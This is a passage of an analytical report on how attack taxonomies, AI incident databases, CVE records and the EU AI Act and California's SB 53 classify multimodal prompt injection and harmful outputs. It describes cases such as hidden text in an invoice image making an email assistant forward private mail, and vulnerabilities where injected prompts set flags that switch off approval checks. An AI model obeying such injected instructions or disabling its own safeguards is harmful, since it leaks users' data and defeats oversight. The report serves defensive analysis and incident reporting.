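Instead of creating a category for each medium, a taxonomy can record the medium as a facet, an attribute listed alongside the category, which keeps the taxonomy much smaller. Four input modalities can be combined in 15 ways ($2^4 - 1$), so a tree with a branch for each combination would turn the 13 attacks in the generative half of NIST's index into 195 categories. With facets, an analyst keeps the 13 categories and adds four yes-or-no fields, and these 17 items can distinguish the same 195 cases.

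A tree needs $c(2^m - 1)$ branches to cover $c$ categories and $m$ modalities, while a faceted scheme needs only $c + m$ items. If models took in a fifth modality, such as readings from a robot's touch sensors, the tree would grow to 403 branches, while the faceted scheme would need one more item.

Cisco avoids this growth by naming only a few combinations, so some attacks have no specific entry, such as one that needs both a spoken sentence and a picture. An analyst would have to use a general entry such as Convergence Payload Injection, which doesn't identify the media.

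Named categories do help with planning. Someone reviewing a voice assistant is more likely to think of hidden commands after reading "Audio Command Injection" than after seeing an empty field marked "audio". But a publisher can also prompt reviewers by listing such attacks as examples under each category, rather than as separate categories.

Several recent schemes already use facets. *Securing AI Systems* (Kiribuchi, Zenitani and Semitsu, 2025), written for the Japan AI Safety Institute, sorts attacks into 11 types by technical method. For each type, a table lists the impact, the attacker's capabilities, the modality and the kind of model. Kiribuchi et al. chose this design partly because they found NIST's overlapping entries confusing. Their prompt injection type corresponds to six NIST entries. Merging these loses detail, but the impact column restores some of it by separating leaked data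 from bypassed safeguards.

Kiribuchi and colleagues summarise published experiments in their modality column, and they caution that an attack may also work in media the column doesn't list. An incident record would need to describe what happened in one case.

*Agents of Chaos* (Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar design for 284 attacks on AI agents. It sorts the attacks into eight classes by how they work and records details such as the delivery channel, the attacker's objective and the impact in separate fields. Malicious instructions can therefore count as the same mechanism whether they arrive in a web page, an email or a document. *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security* (2026) goes further and has no exclusive categories. It describes each threat along four dimensions, such as the part of the system affected and the security property violated, and allows several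 labels on each dimension.

A single main class with facets seems the better choice for incident records, because people can count each incident once and still search by any field.

### What a faceted record could look like

The modality fields are more useful if they record whether the harm depended on each input, not just whether the input was present. Almost every request to a chat model includes some text, so a field that only recorded the presence of text would nearly always be "yes". An investigator can test whether the harm depended on an input by swapping that input for a neutral one.

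Here are sample records for the invoice with pale text and for the cleaning products, written before anyone knows what the second user wanted:

| Field | Invoice | Cleaning products |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful result | Assistant forwarded private mail to an outside address | Model gave amounts for a mixture that releases chlorine gas |
| Intent | Deliberate | Unknown |
| Attack category and edition | Indirect prompt injection, NIST AI 100-2e2025 | None yet |
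| Harm depended on text input | No | Yes |
| Harm depended on image input | Yes | Yes |
| Harm depended on audio input | No | No |
| Harm depended on video input | No | No |
| Harmful only in combination | No | Yes |
| When the instruction became readable | On arrival | Not applicable |
| Safeguard | Absent: sending mail needed no approval | Unknown |

The text field for the invoice is "no" because the mail would have been sent whatever the user typed. The hidden words were in a picture, so they count as image input.

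If the second user turns out to have wanted chlorine gas, the analyst changes "unknown" to "deliberate". If the user also bypassed a safeguard, the analyst adds an attack category. The other fields about the inputs stay the same.

"Harmful only in combination" has to be a separate field because inputs of the same kind can also be harmful only together. The three pictures that together suggest a suicide by overdose would be marked "yes" only for images, as the invoice would.

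A record like this takes longer to complete than a single label, and people will leave fields blank. A blank field is better than a forced guess, as long as anyone who publishes counts also reports how many fields were blank.

### High coverage from vague categories

Coverage figures mean little unless the categories are specific enough to guide a decision, because a scheme with the single category "AI problem" would cover every reported incident.

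When Huwyler tested his scheme on incidents, two of its nine domains, Misuse and Unreliable Outputs, accounted for 88% of the cases. Misuse includes prompt injection, deepfakes, disinformation and employees' unauthorised use of AI. These need very different responses, so the label gives a developer little help. He reports the results only by domain, so the test doesn't show how well the 53 narrower threat categories work.

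His descriptions of the test also conflict. In the methods section, Unreliable Outputs and Biases are the most common failures, but in the results Misuse comes first and he explains why there are so few cases of bias. The incidents are from 2019 to 2025 in one passage and from less than six months of 2025 in the other. He doesn't mention a second person checking the labels.

A larger comparison shows how much a coverage score depends on the standard used. In *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems*, Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty (2026) scored 16 frameworks against 193 threats to systems in which several AI agents work together. They gave a framework 1 for minimal guidance on a threat, 2 for moderate and indirect guidance, and 3 for a direct and specific remedy. They counted a threat as covered if the framework scored at least 2.

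| Framework | Covered (score 2 or 3) | Direct and specific (score 3) |
|---|---|---|
| OWASP's guide to agentic applications | 65.3% | 14.5% |
| US Defense Department's generative AI toolkit | 62.2% | 4.7% |
| ATFAA-SHIELD | 62.2% | 3.1% |
| MITRE ATLAS | 52.8% | 9.8% |

OWASP leads on both total coverage and specific guidance, but it offers a direct remedy for only 28 of the 126 threats it covers and addresses the rest indirectly. ATLAS ranks fourth on total coverage but second on specific guidance, ahead of two frameworks that apparently cover more threats. The right-hand column is more useful for a team that wants instructions it can follow.

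The way the list of threats was made is another reason for caution. Nguyen and colleagues had generative AI draft about 1,700 candidates, had a certified specialist review them, and then grouped them into 193 items. They told the AI to explain how each threat differed from known risks to single models, so that the list wouldn't repeat what publications such as NIST's taxonomy already covered. A list made this way will tend to contain threats that existing frameworks omit, so low scores are partly a result of the design.

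One of the five items that no framework covered is "Other Multi-Agent Trust Exploitation Risks". This is a catch-all category, so no framework could probably offer a specific remedy for it.

None of this tests whether the frameworks can handle images or sound, because none of the nine threat groups concerns modality. One threat does involve instructions hidden in an image's metadata, but Nguyen and colleagues filed it under "Parameter Tuning and Configuration Poisoning", where someone looking for image-based attacks would be unlikely to find it.

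Comparisons between taxonomies can inflate coverage in the same way. *MCP-38* (2026) lists 38 threats to systems that use the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to tools. It reports covering all ten OWASP categories for language models, but it counts a category as covered if even one threat matches. Indirect prompt injection counts towards two categories, Prompt Injection and Data and Model Poisoning. *Beyond the Mandate* (2026), which is about a payment protocol for AI agents, includes partial as well as full matches in its reported coverage of 67%.

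*On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security* (2026) handles this more carefully. Its test attacks represent 11 of 25 OWASP threat categories. The paper counts a category as represented if the tests include at least one attack of that type, and it does not claim to cover every variant.

A score can also depend on someone's judgement of what counts as a match. In *Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems*, Díaz Ferreyra, Kumar and colleagues (2026) used three methods to look for threats in one company's software, which reads customers' emails and PDF attachments and writes market reports. They checked the results against the nine categories in OWASP's 2025 list that applied to the software. One method found threats in three categories and the other two in four. All three missed supply chain problems, improper output handling, excessive agency,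 system prompt leakage and misinformation.

The method with the lowest score got no credit for prompt injection, although it identified evasion attacks that manipulate outside inputs to change the model's behaviour. OWASP's definition of prompt injection is broad enough to include these attacks. Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues deliberately avoided doubtful matches, but a more generous reader could have raised the method's score from three to four without finding any new threat.

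The study covers only one system and doesn't separate text from images. It still suggests that even a method built for AI can miss half of a well-known list.

### Would two people choose the same label?

Researchers usually measure agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the matches that two people would get by luck:

$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

Here $P_o$ is the share of cases on which they agree and $P_e$ is the share expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

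Two people who assigned Huwyler's nine domains at random, but in the same proportions as he did, would agree on about 45% of cases, mostly because both would often choose Misuse. If two analysts agreed on 80% of cases, correcting for this chance agreement would give a kappa of about 0.64. Broad categories can therefore make agreement, like coverage, look better than it is.

Truong-Le and colleagues provide the most relevant figures for a faceted scheme. Agreement (kappa) was 0.75 for the class of attack but only 0.37 for the part of the system that a safeguard acts on. Their written rules for borderline cases probably helped agreement on the class. For example, an attack counts as memory poisoning only if it needs the poisoned memory to work, not if the memory merely delivers an instruction. The lower figure suggests that a facet is not automatically easier to agree on than a category.

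Their coders also had only 164 of 367 attack records in common. Kappa can be calculated only for cases that both coders have labelled, so it doesn't include disagreement about what to record as an attack. This could matter a great deal for multimodal failures, because one analyst might record a picture and a caption as one attack and another might record them as two.

People seem to agree more easily on what harm occurred than on how a system failed. In *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), two coders independently labelled 150 incidents involving children. Their agreement was acceptable for harm categories but only moderate for failure modes. This supports describing the harmful result first and adding the cause later.

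People can still agree closely on causes in the right conditions. *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (2025) reports a kappa of 0.89 for the root causes of breakdowns in services that run AI models. The engineers had only four categories and a rulebook they had revised after a trial. They presumably also had technical records that news readers would lack. The result comes from just 31 relabelled incidents, but the low end of its margin of error is 0.75.

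High agreement doesn't require a short list of categories, either. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) used 24 risk types from the MIT AI Risk Repository and reached a kappa between 0.88 and 0.90. Both coders appear to have been language models, since the researchers ran them three times and checked one against a human. Two models may share biases, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between people. However, the one they checked matched the human closely, with a kappa of 0.92 on 100 incidents.

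*Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (2026) reports a kappa of only 0.20 between OWASP's expert ranking and a ranking based on incidents. This low value reflects disagreement about which risks matter most, and doesn't show that people would label the same event differently.

Analysts classifying multimodal failures will probably agree more on some fields than on others. Two analysts with the original files should usually agree on whether a picture was involved, and they can test whether the harm depended on it. Intent and the state of the safeguards will be harder to agree on, because outsiders rarely have the evidence. A publisher could measure agreement in a small study by giving several analysts the same 100 cases and calculating kappa for each field, then rewrite or drop the fields with low agreement.

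## What do gaps in the categories do to incident records?

Gaps in the categories carry over into incident records. If pale hidden text in an invoice makes an email assistant forward its user's private mail, the theft could be recorded in at least four systems, but none of their published fields would show that the attack came in an image.

The Responsible AI Collaborative runs the AI Incident Database, a public archive. The OECD has an incident monitor and has published a common framework for reporting incidents. MITRE runs AI Incident Sharing, where organisations report attacks in confidence. The CVE system (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) gives an identifier to each publicly disclosed flaw in a product, usually with a CWE weakness type and a CVSS severity score.

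### Which events get in?

In the AI Incident Database, an incident is an alleged harm or near harm in which an AI system played an important part. Editors ask whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the system (Atherton and McGregor, 2026, *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*). The invoice theft qualifies because it probably would not have. If a researcher had sent the same invoice to a test account, editors would normally file the demonstration as an "issue" or leave it out.

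Failed attacks are harder to classify. If a colleague noticed the theft starting and disconnected the assistant, the database would count the attempt as a near harm, because someone outside the system intervened. If the assistant's own approval step stopped the mail, the database usually wouldn't. The OECD's equivalent, a "hazard", is any event that could plausibly lead to harm, so the term might cover both cases.

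vuln.today's *CWE-1427*, a page on a site that tracks vulnerabilities, lists 17 CVE records under the weakness type for prompt input. None of them appears in the US government's catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers have exploited. The AI Incident Database would probably treat most of these as issues. Conversely, if the company had built its email assistant in-house, the theft would be an incident but might never get a CVE identifier, because a CVE record describes a product and its affected versions.

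Even the meaning of "incident" varies. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) uses the word for events that "did or could have caused harm", which includes much of what the OECD calls a hazard.

### What each record would hold

| System | Main contents of a record | Where someone could mention the image |
|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | Date, description, developer, deployer, harmed parties, implicated systems, source reports | Description or source reports |
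| OECD reporting framework | 29 criteria, seven of them mandatory | Description, supporting material or steps to reproduce |
| MITRE AI Incident Sharing | Affected AI components, system and users, the attacker, how someone detected the attack | MITRE's public description doesn't specify |
| CVE | Product, versions, weakness type, severity score, description | Description |

The AI Incident Database records modality for some events. Its preferred tags distinguish systems that generate images, video and audio, and a narrower tag covers voice cloning. These tags describe what an AI system produced, so a researcher can search for frauds that used a cloned voice. Atherton and McGregor list no tag, however, for a recording that hijacks a voice assistant.

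The OECD's framework has a similar gap. Perset, Aranda and Rispal (2025), in *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*, gathered 88 possible criteria from four existing resources. They kept ten that appeared in at least three of the four, then added 19 that supplied other essential details. Only one of the final 29 comes under "data and input", and that criterion is whether the incident was related to the system's training data.

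The framework also has a mandatory question about how the AI system relates to the incident. The options include direct cause, contributing factor, failure to act and human error, but none plainly describes an outsider attacking the system. The closest option is "overreliance and intentional misuse", which groups an attacker with a user who trusts the system too much.

A person filling in this form could still use the free-text boxes to explain everything. The OECD's monitor, however, takes its material from the news. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* explained in September 2025 that language models decide whether each event is an incident or a hazard, and write its summary, harm type and other details from three news articles. They do this when the event first enters the monitor, which adds articles for only four days.

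That timing could easily leave the image out of the record. Suppose newspapers report on Monday that an AI assistant leaked private mail, and a security company explains the pale text two weeks later. The monitor's summary would describe only a leak. The OECD warns that articles arriving after the four days are likely to be misclassified as a separate event, so the technical explanation might even be counted as a second incident.

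MITRE's system is more likely to get technical details because the affected organisation supplies them. Colter, Bendelac and colleagues (2024), in *Threat Informed Defense to Secure AI*, based it on STIX 2.1, an existing standard for exchanging information about cyberattacks. According to MITRE's announcement, anyone can submit an incident, but only trusted contributors receive the anonymised data. Researchers outside that group therefore can't use the records to count attacks through images.

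### How real vulnerability records label injections

MITRE's *CWE-1427*, added in November 2024, covers products that build prompts from outside data in such a way that the model can't distinguish users' input from developers' instructions. MITRE lists "prompt injection" as an alternative name. But in a note to people who assign weakness types, it says a different entry might be needed for jailbreaks, or for prompts built from untrusted third-party sources, "as may occur with indirect prompt injection". It doesn't name that entry, so an analyst classifying the invoice case could reasonably choose CWE-1427 or look for another entry.

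The entry's examples all involve text. In one, a program prompts a chatbot to compare two CWE entries, and the attacker types an extra instruction after an entry number. MITRE's fix is to accept only "CWE-" followed by digits. This works because all valid inputs follow one fixed format. An email assistant has no such rule for invoices, because they can contain almost any words or pictures.

Publishers of CVE records do use CWE-1427 for indirect injections. CVE-2026-54142, published in November 2026, is close to the invoice case. It concerns OpenHuman, an AI agent that people can connect to Gmail, Slack or Notion. According to vuln.today, an attacker could send content to one of these accounts and make the agent forward email in the background without asking the user. The vulnerability scored 8.7 out of 10, which is in the "high" range. CVE-2026-114107, which also scored 8.7, concerns a trading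 agent called Vibe-Trading. Instructions planted in a document or web page could make the agent run commands with full control of its container.

Neither description specifies the medium. The document given to Vibe-Trading could be typed text or a scan. None of the ten high-severity records at the top of vuln.today's list identifies a picture or recording as the carrier of an injection, so none is a clear example of the invoice attack. There may be one elsewhere in the CVE system, but a search by CWE-1427 wouldn't find it if it were filed under another weakness type.

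A search for "image" finds different problems. *CVE-2026-12491* (2026), in the US vulnerability database NVD, describes a flaw in vLLM, widely used software for running language models. vLLM mishandles data about a picture's orientation and transparency, so the model may misread the picture. An attacker might be able to hide something in the transparent pixels, although NVD mentions only misinterpretation. *CVE-2026-12491* (2026), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, gives the same flaw a score of 4.8 and the type "Unavailable / Other".

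NVD's *CVE-2026-14898* describes a flaw in OpenAI's Codex app that let attackers leak private data through an image request. An attacker who had injected an instruction into a tool's result or other untrusted content could make the app load an image from a web address containing the data. A count of CVE descriptions containing the word "image" would therefore include this flaw even if the injection was plain text, and would miss an injection in a scan described only as a "document".

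The CVSS severity score doesn't show whether an attack came through text, an image or audio either. It is based on whether the attacker can act over a network, how complex the attack is, what privileges it needs, whether a user must do something, and how badly it affects confidentiality, integrity and availability. An email, a scanned invoice and a voice message sent over the internet would all count as network attacks.

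### Are events missing from the counts?

There is good evidence that some labels are missing or wrong. The vLLM flaw has no useful type in INCIBE's record. vuln.today lists CVE-2026-106020 under CWE-1427, but the summary describes building-management software from Johnson Controls that can load an attacker's file instead of the legitimate one, and nothing in it involves a language model. The publisher may have mistyped CWE-427, the entry for uncontrolled search paths. A single wrong record matters here because it would be about 6% of the total.

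That mistake inflates the count of prompt injections. The claim that injections through images and sound are undercounted is a plausible inference from the missing fields, since nobody can count incidents by a field that doesn't exist. But no one has checked how many known image attacks appear in these databases under a label that would identify them. OWASP instead attributes the low number of recorded injections to developers' efforts to prevent them, which could also be partly right.

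Accidents pose a more obvious problem for traditional vulnerability databases, which, as Huwyler points out, don't track how often models hallucinate or show bias. If a model tells an innocent user how much of two cleaning products to mix, there might be no faulty line of code and no version that fixes the problem. If the user got hurt and a newspaper covered it, the AI Incident Database and the OECD's monitor could both record the event.

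Some of the lost detail is recoverable because the AI Incident Database keeps the full text of its source reports. There were 6,173 of these by May 2026, according to *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports*, a NIST workshop talk (McGregor, 2026). Several reports can concern one incident. Someone could read the reports and add the input medium wherever a source mentions it, which would also give a first estimate of how many image and audio attacks the existing tags don't identify.

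This repair doesn't work when the source omits the medium. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024) reviewed more than 750 incidents and two taxonomies applied to them, and concluded that some uncertainty in incident reports is unavoidable, including about the cause and the extent of harm.

### Why the trends don't match

The databases produce very different totals. Anti-Corruption Report's *From CEO Deepfakes to AI Slop, AI Incident Tracking Ramps Up* reported in 2025 that the AI Incident Database held 1,140 incidents, while the OECD's tracker was adding about 330 reports a month. At that rate, the tracker would add as many reports in three and a half months as the database held in total. Most of this gap is probably because people review the database's entries, while the OECD gathers its reports largely automatically.

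The OECD has also changed its method. Before November 2024 it used older machine-learning techniques to find incidents, and it has been re-annotating those years with the new method. Until it finishes, a rise in recorded incidents across November 2024 could come from the new method. The OECD's explanation of the method gives two different daily averages for incidents and hazards, around ten in one place and 30 in another.

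Two catalogues of the same CVE records can disagree too. vuln.today lists 17 under CWE-1427 and rates none as critical. GCVE's *CWE-1427* lists 19, including a critical one in a set of tools that Amazon publishes for AI agents. The sites may update at different times, but the version of CVSS matters as well. These are the scores for two flaws in Amazon's tools, both recorded in August 2026:

| Flaw | CVSS 3.1 | CVSS 4.0 |
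|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-18733, in the tool that runs shell commands | 8.8 | 7.5 |
| CVE-2026-78379, in the tool that runs Python code | 8.1 | 9.2 |

The shell flaw scores as more severe than the Python flaw under version 3.1 but less severe under version 4.0. An analyst who mixed the two versions could find a change in severity that came only from the scoring.

These differences are well documented and have little to do with modality. A missing modality field adds another problem, because people will mention the medium in free text more often once they learn to look for it. Suppose attackers carry out 100 injections through images in each of two years. If descriptions mention the image in 10% of cases in the first year and 30% in the second, a text search will make the attacks appear to have tripled.

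A new field would cause a similar jump at first. Atherton and McGregor don't require editors to research missing system tags when they revise an old incident. If the database added an "image input" tag in 2027 under the same rule, most earlier attacks would lack it. Anyone publishing a trend would need to start it in 2027 or tag the old records first.

Broad themes avoid some of this trouble. OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) sorts coverage into 14 clusters and tracks each one's share of the total. The invoice theft might fit under cyberattacks or privacy. But the shares measure coverage rather than the number of incidents, so a growing share for either cluster could mean more attacks, more interest from journalists, or less coverage of everything else.

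Even perfect incident counts wouldn't show whether assistants were becoming safer. McGregor compares AI incidents with car accidents, which people judge against the distance travelled. If companies process ten times as many invoices with AI and thefts double, the risk per invoice has fallen by 80%. The same calculation for images would require the number of images the assistants had read as well as the number of incidents.

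### Does a fix reach other systems?

A CVE record can be a good way to spread a fix when the flaw is in shared software. The vLLM record lists several Red Hat packages that contain the library, so a company using one of them can learn that it is affected without knowing about transparent pixels.

The system works less well when different products share a design mistake. In the first of Amazon's two flaws, a crafted prompt could set a parameter called `non_interactive` to "true", which stopped the tool from asking the user for approval. Amazon fixed this in version 0.8.0. Three weeks later it published the second flaw, in which a prompt could switch off approval for the Python tool in a slightly different way. In October, a record for MoviePilot, an unrelated product, described injected content that made the model set `confirm_dangerous` to "true" and bypass a list of forbidden commands.

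In all three cases the model could turn off a check meant to restrain it. GCVE lists each Amazon flaw as CWE-1427, and MoviePilot's flaw has the same label. The shared label evidently didn't prevent the later flaws. We can't tell whether a more specific one would have, since Amazon's engineers knew about the first flaw in detail and MoviePilot's developers may never have looked at Amazon's records.

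The example is also relevant to the invoice, because a developer may rely on user approval to stop text in an image from sending mail. If injected text can switch off the approval, the defence fails for every medium. An image label wouldn't show this, but a description of the safeguard and how it failed would.

MITRE's *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting* is the page for the general label, CWE-1427, in D3FEND, a catalogue of defensive techniques. It lists no related defences. The links on such pages are experimental and the CWE entry itself suggests several measures, so the gap is in the connections between the catalogues. A security tool that follows the links automatically would still find no defences.

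The argument that poor labels delay fixes for image and audio attacks is reasonable but untested. Chen, Wang and colleagues found that an altered recording can work on two voice agents because they share an audio encoder. If the first company to suffer a theft this way reported only "prompt injection", the second would have no reason to think its own encoder was affected. Nobody has documented a second theft caused by such a missing detail.

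### Better flaw reports

Several researchers have proposed systems for AI flaws that don't fit the CVE model. Cattell and Ghosh (2024) suggested a similar process for judging AI flaws in general, including undesired behaviour that isn't a security problem. This process could cover the dangerous answer an innocent user received about cleaning products, even before anyone got hurt.

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) proposes standard flaw reports, disclosure programmes that protect good-faith researchers from legal action, and shared infrastructure for sending each report to everyone it may affect. A researcher who found that an altered recording worked as an attack on one voice agent could then alert other developers who used the same encoder. A standard form would make this easier only if it recorded the shared component and enough detail to reproduce the attack.

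Later work focuses more on how institutions handle reports. Wei and Heim set out seven dimensions for designing an incident reporting system, including its policy goal and who submits reports. The policy goal should determine which fields a report includes. A regulator that wants to know which harms are growing can do without the invoice image, but a company trying to block the same attack probably needs it. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (Gomez, Ball and colleagues, 2026) proposes criteria for when an incident needs international coordination, since no operational ones existed.

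McGregor put "Common Data Fields" and "Naming Things" on his list of tasks for NIST. He also noted that information about accidents can expose a company to product liability claims, an obstacle that a better form can't remove. Companies find it easier to cooperate on security. A firm whose assistant leaked mail may be willing to report an attack but much less willing to report that the assistant sent the mail by mistake.

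### Would a longer form mean fewer reports?

The usual objection to extra fields is that busy people will give up. In IT Brew's *MITRE debuts AI incident-sharing initiative* (2024), Christina Liaghati, who managed MITRE's work on trustworthy and secure AI, said MITRE had deliberately kept the number of required fields on its incident form low to make sharing easier. The OECD likewise made only seven of its 29 criteria mandatory.

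People with experience collecting reports made these judgements, and they are probably right about the direction of the effect, but the judgements don't show how many reports an extra question deters. MITRE or the OECD could find out by showing an optional question about the input medium to half of the people who open the form, then comparing how many in each group finish it.

Fixed questions can also miss new kinds of cases. *AI Incident Collection*, from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, describes a 1970 US law that made banks file a highly structured report on any transaction above $10,000. Criminals found ways to move money without triggering a report. A later amendment added a report on suspicious activity, with free text and categories that the authorities update as new trends emerge. A list of attack media would also need such updates, and a free-text box for cases that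 don't fit.

The person who reports an event doesn't have to classify it, though. In the AI Incident Database, submitters can provide a source document, while editors write the normalised record and choose the tags. An editor could add "image" and "readable on arrival" to the invoice theft without lengthening the public form. The OECD could use its language models to extract the same facts from news articles, as long as "unknown" was an allowed value.

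This moves the work to editors, who may not have time for it, and it depends on what the reporter supplied. For an attack through an image or a recording, the original file is the most useful thing to request. An editor might see the pale text in a screenshot of the invoice but couldn't tell whether the file also contained an optimised perturbation. Because the file is a working attack and may hold confidential information, it belongs in a restricted system such as MITRE's, with only the description made public.

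## Do compliance rules and laws depend on these categories?

Companies can mostly choose whether to report an attack to a voluntary incident database, but a law can require them to prevent or report it. If the law names particular attacks, a company can argue that its failure was something else. That argument is harder when the law refers only to harm, because the victim's loss is the same whatever the attack is called.

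Europe and California have rules of both kinds, and the EU also bans some AI systems because of what they produce. The attack categories matter less in these laws than in the checklists companies use to show they comply.

### The attacks listed in Article 15

The EU's AI Act reserves its main technical requirements for "high-risk" systems, such as AI in medical devices or in decisions about education and employment. A tool that scores CVs for a recruiter is almost certainly high-risk. An assistant that reads a company's invoices probably isn't, so Article 15, which covers accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, wouldn't apply to it even if it failed badly.

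Paragraph 5 of the article, which is on the European Commission's *Article 15* page, starts with a general duty. High-risk systems must withstand "unauthorised third parties" who exploit vulnerabilities to change how a system is used, what it produces or how well it works. Providers (the companies that develop the systems) must also, where appropriate, have technical solutions for:

- data poisoning, which manipulates the training data
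- model poisoning, which manipulates pre-trained components
- adversarial examples or model evasion, meaning inputs designed to cause the model to make a mistake
- confidentiality attacks
- model flaws

Prompt injection isn't on the list, but this probably matters little. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) reads the list as non-exhaustive, and the general duty doesn't specify any attacks. A candidate who hides an instruction in his CV is trying to alter the tool's output without permission, so the provider has to guard against this anyway. The instruction is arguably also an input designed to cause a mistake, if approving the wrong candidate counts as one.

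An optimised perturbation in a scanned CV fits the Act's list even better, because it is a standard adversarial example. NIST's index has the opposite gap, since it lists prompt injection under generative AI but evasion only under predictive AI. A compliance officer copying the Act's list and a security analyst copying NIST's could therefore each miss a different version of the same attack.

"Model flaws" is the vaguest item. Nolte and colleagues note that the term has no established meaning in machine learning research. It could mean only coding errors, but they argue for a wider reading that includes any flaw someone could use to exploit an AI-specific vulnerability. On that reading, a model's inability to separate data from instructions would qualify. The wider reading covers more failures, but only as a catch-all that gives providers no guidance on what to build or test.

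They also suggest deciding whether a vulnerability is AI-specific by imagining the model replaced with a program that follows fixed rules written by people. A program that only searched CVs for certain qualifications would ignore the candidate's hidden order, so the injection is AI-specific whether he types, scans or speaks it. If the recruiter's website also let strangers download applicants' files, that weakness would remain after the replacement, so it would be an ordinary security flaw.

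### One dangerous answer under two paragraphs

Combined-input failures are harder to place because the relevant paragraph depends on the user's intentions. Suppose a user gave a high-risk system a photograph and a question, and it told him how much of two cleaning products to mix. If he wanted to make chlorine gas, he designed the combined input to get round the model's safety behaviour. Nolte and colleagues consider jailbreaks closer to cybersecurity than to robustness, which suggests that paragraph 5 applies. But the term "unauthorised third parties" fits awkwardly when the user is a paying customer.

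The innocent user's case belongs under paragraph 4, which covers errors, faults and inconsistencies, including those that arise when a system interacts with people. Systems must be "as resilient as possible" against these errors but only "resilient" against attacks, and paragraph 4 requires organisational measures as well as technical ones. Nolte and colleagues infer that the law is stricter about accidents, perhaps because providers have more control over them than over attackers.

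This split is less serious than a gap in a taxonomy because a provider has to satisfy both paragraphs, and checking the photograph and the question together would help with both. Which paragraph applies would matter more after someone got hurt, in a dispute over whether the provider had done enough.

Nolte and colleagues also argue that a provider should assess each component of a system separately and then combine the results. This would help with attacks through images, because the assessment would cover the vision encoder and the image-resizing software. But a provider that only tested text and images separately could still miss the cleaning products case.

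### When the duty starts, and what a standard could add

Article 15 doesn't apply to anyone yet, because the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the high-risk requirements. They now start on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include recruitment, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

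Some systems will be exempt for longer. A CV tool already on the market in December 2027 has to comply only if its provider significantly changes the design. Adding image input to a text-only tool would probably be such a change. If the tool is intended for public authorities, the provider must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design stays the same.

The delay was partly due to late technical standards, which the Commission had asked the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to finish by 30 April 2025. Their draft cybersecurity standard is prEN 18282. Once the Commission accepts such a standard, a provider that follows it is presumed to comply with the requirements it covers.

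The standard's final wording may therefore have more practical effect than the list in Article 15. If the standard required tests for every kind of input a system accepts, including files after resizing or conversion, it would cover the scanned CV without a new category. But if it required only one test for each named attack, a provider could test some typed injections and still benefit from the presumption.

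Providers can also meet Article 15's cybersecurity requirements in a way that doesn't depend on the list of attacks. European Union lawmakers confirmed in the Omnibus that complying with the Cyber Resilience Act can count as meeting those requirements, as far as the product's declaration of conformity covers them. The Cyber Resilience Act applies to hardware and software generally, and its requirements are broad, such as protecting confidential data and not selling products with known exploitable vulnerabilities. A provider relying on it couldn't argue that prompt injection isn't covered because it is missing from a list of attacks.

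### Rules triggered by harm

The AI Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to any of these results:

- a person's death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- infringement of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

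The definition mentions neither attackers nor media. If the recruiter's assistant emails the other applicants' CVs to a stranger, this may infringe data protection law, which protects a fundamental right. This is true whether the assistant followed an instruction in typed text, a scan or a recording, or chose the wrong recipient by mistake.

Article 73 requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to national authorities. Under the Omnibus, some will report to the Commission's AI Office instead, for instance when the same company makes both the system and the general-purpose model inside it. The Omnibus postponed the rules that decide which systems are high-risk, though not Article 73 itself, so the reporting duty will probably have little effect before December 2027.

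Article 55, which already applies, requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" (broadly, the most capable ones) to test their models against attacks and report serious incidents. The EU's general-purpose AI code of practice contains more detailed commitments for companies that sign it, although the Omnibus notes that such codes have limited legal effect.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the largest models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. These include harm from a catastrophic risk, loss of control of a model that causes death or injury, and theft of a model's weights that leads to death or injury.

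| Rule | What triggers a report | Main deadlines |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 73 | Serious incident involving a high-risk system | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for disruption of critical infrastructure |
| EU code of practice | Serious incident involving a model with systemic risk | 15 days; 10 for a death; 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach; 2 for disruption of critical infrastructure |
| SB 53 | Critical safety incident | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |

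These triggers make the attack label mostly irrelevant to whether a company must report. If someone dies after mixing the two cleaning products, a model developer covered by Article 55 can't avoid the duty to report by arguing that no jailbreak took place.

The way a company classifies an incident can still affect its reporting deadline. Under the code, a theft of private data might count as a serious cybersecurity breach, which the company would have five days to report. If the model had disclosed the same data by accident, the company could treat the event as an infringement of fundamental rights and have 15 days to report it.

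The cause also matters because Article 73 requires a provider to report once it establishes a causal link between its system and the harm, or a reasonable likelihood of one, subject to the deadlines above. This duty applies whatever the medium, but a hidden instruction in a scan can make the link hard to see, especially if the provider has deleted the file. The provider may then never realise that it has to report.

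The two reporting schemes require different amounts of detail. Under the code, companies should describe the chain of events, the inputs that contributed, and any safeguards that failed or were bypassed. An honest report would therefore reveal that an attack came in an image, even though the code has no category for such attacks. SB 53 requires only the date, the reason the event qualifies, a short plain description, and whether the company was using the model internally. A developer could meet the description requirement by writing "prompt injection" and a sentence about the damage.

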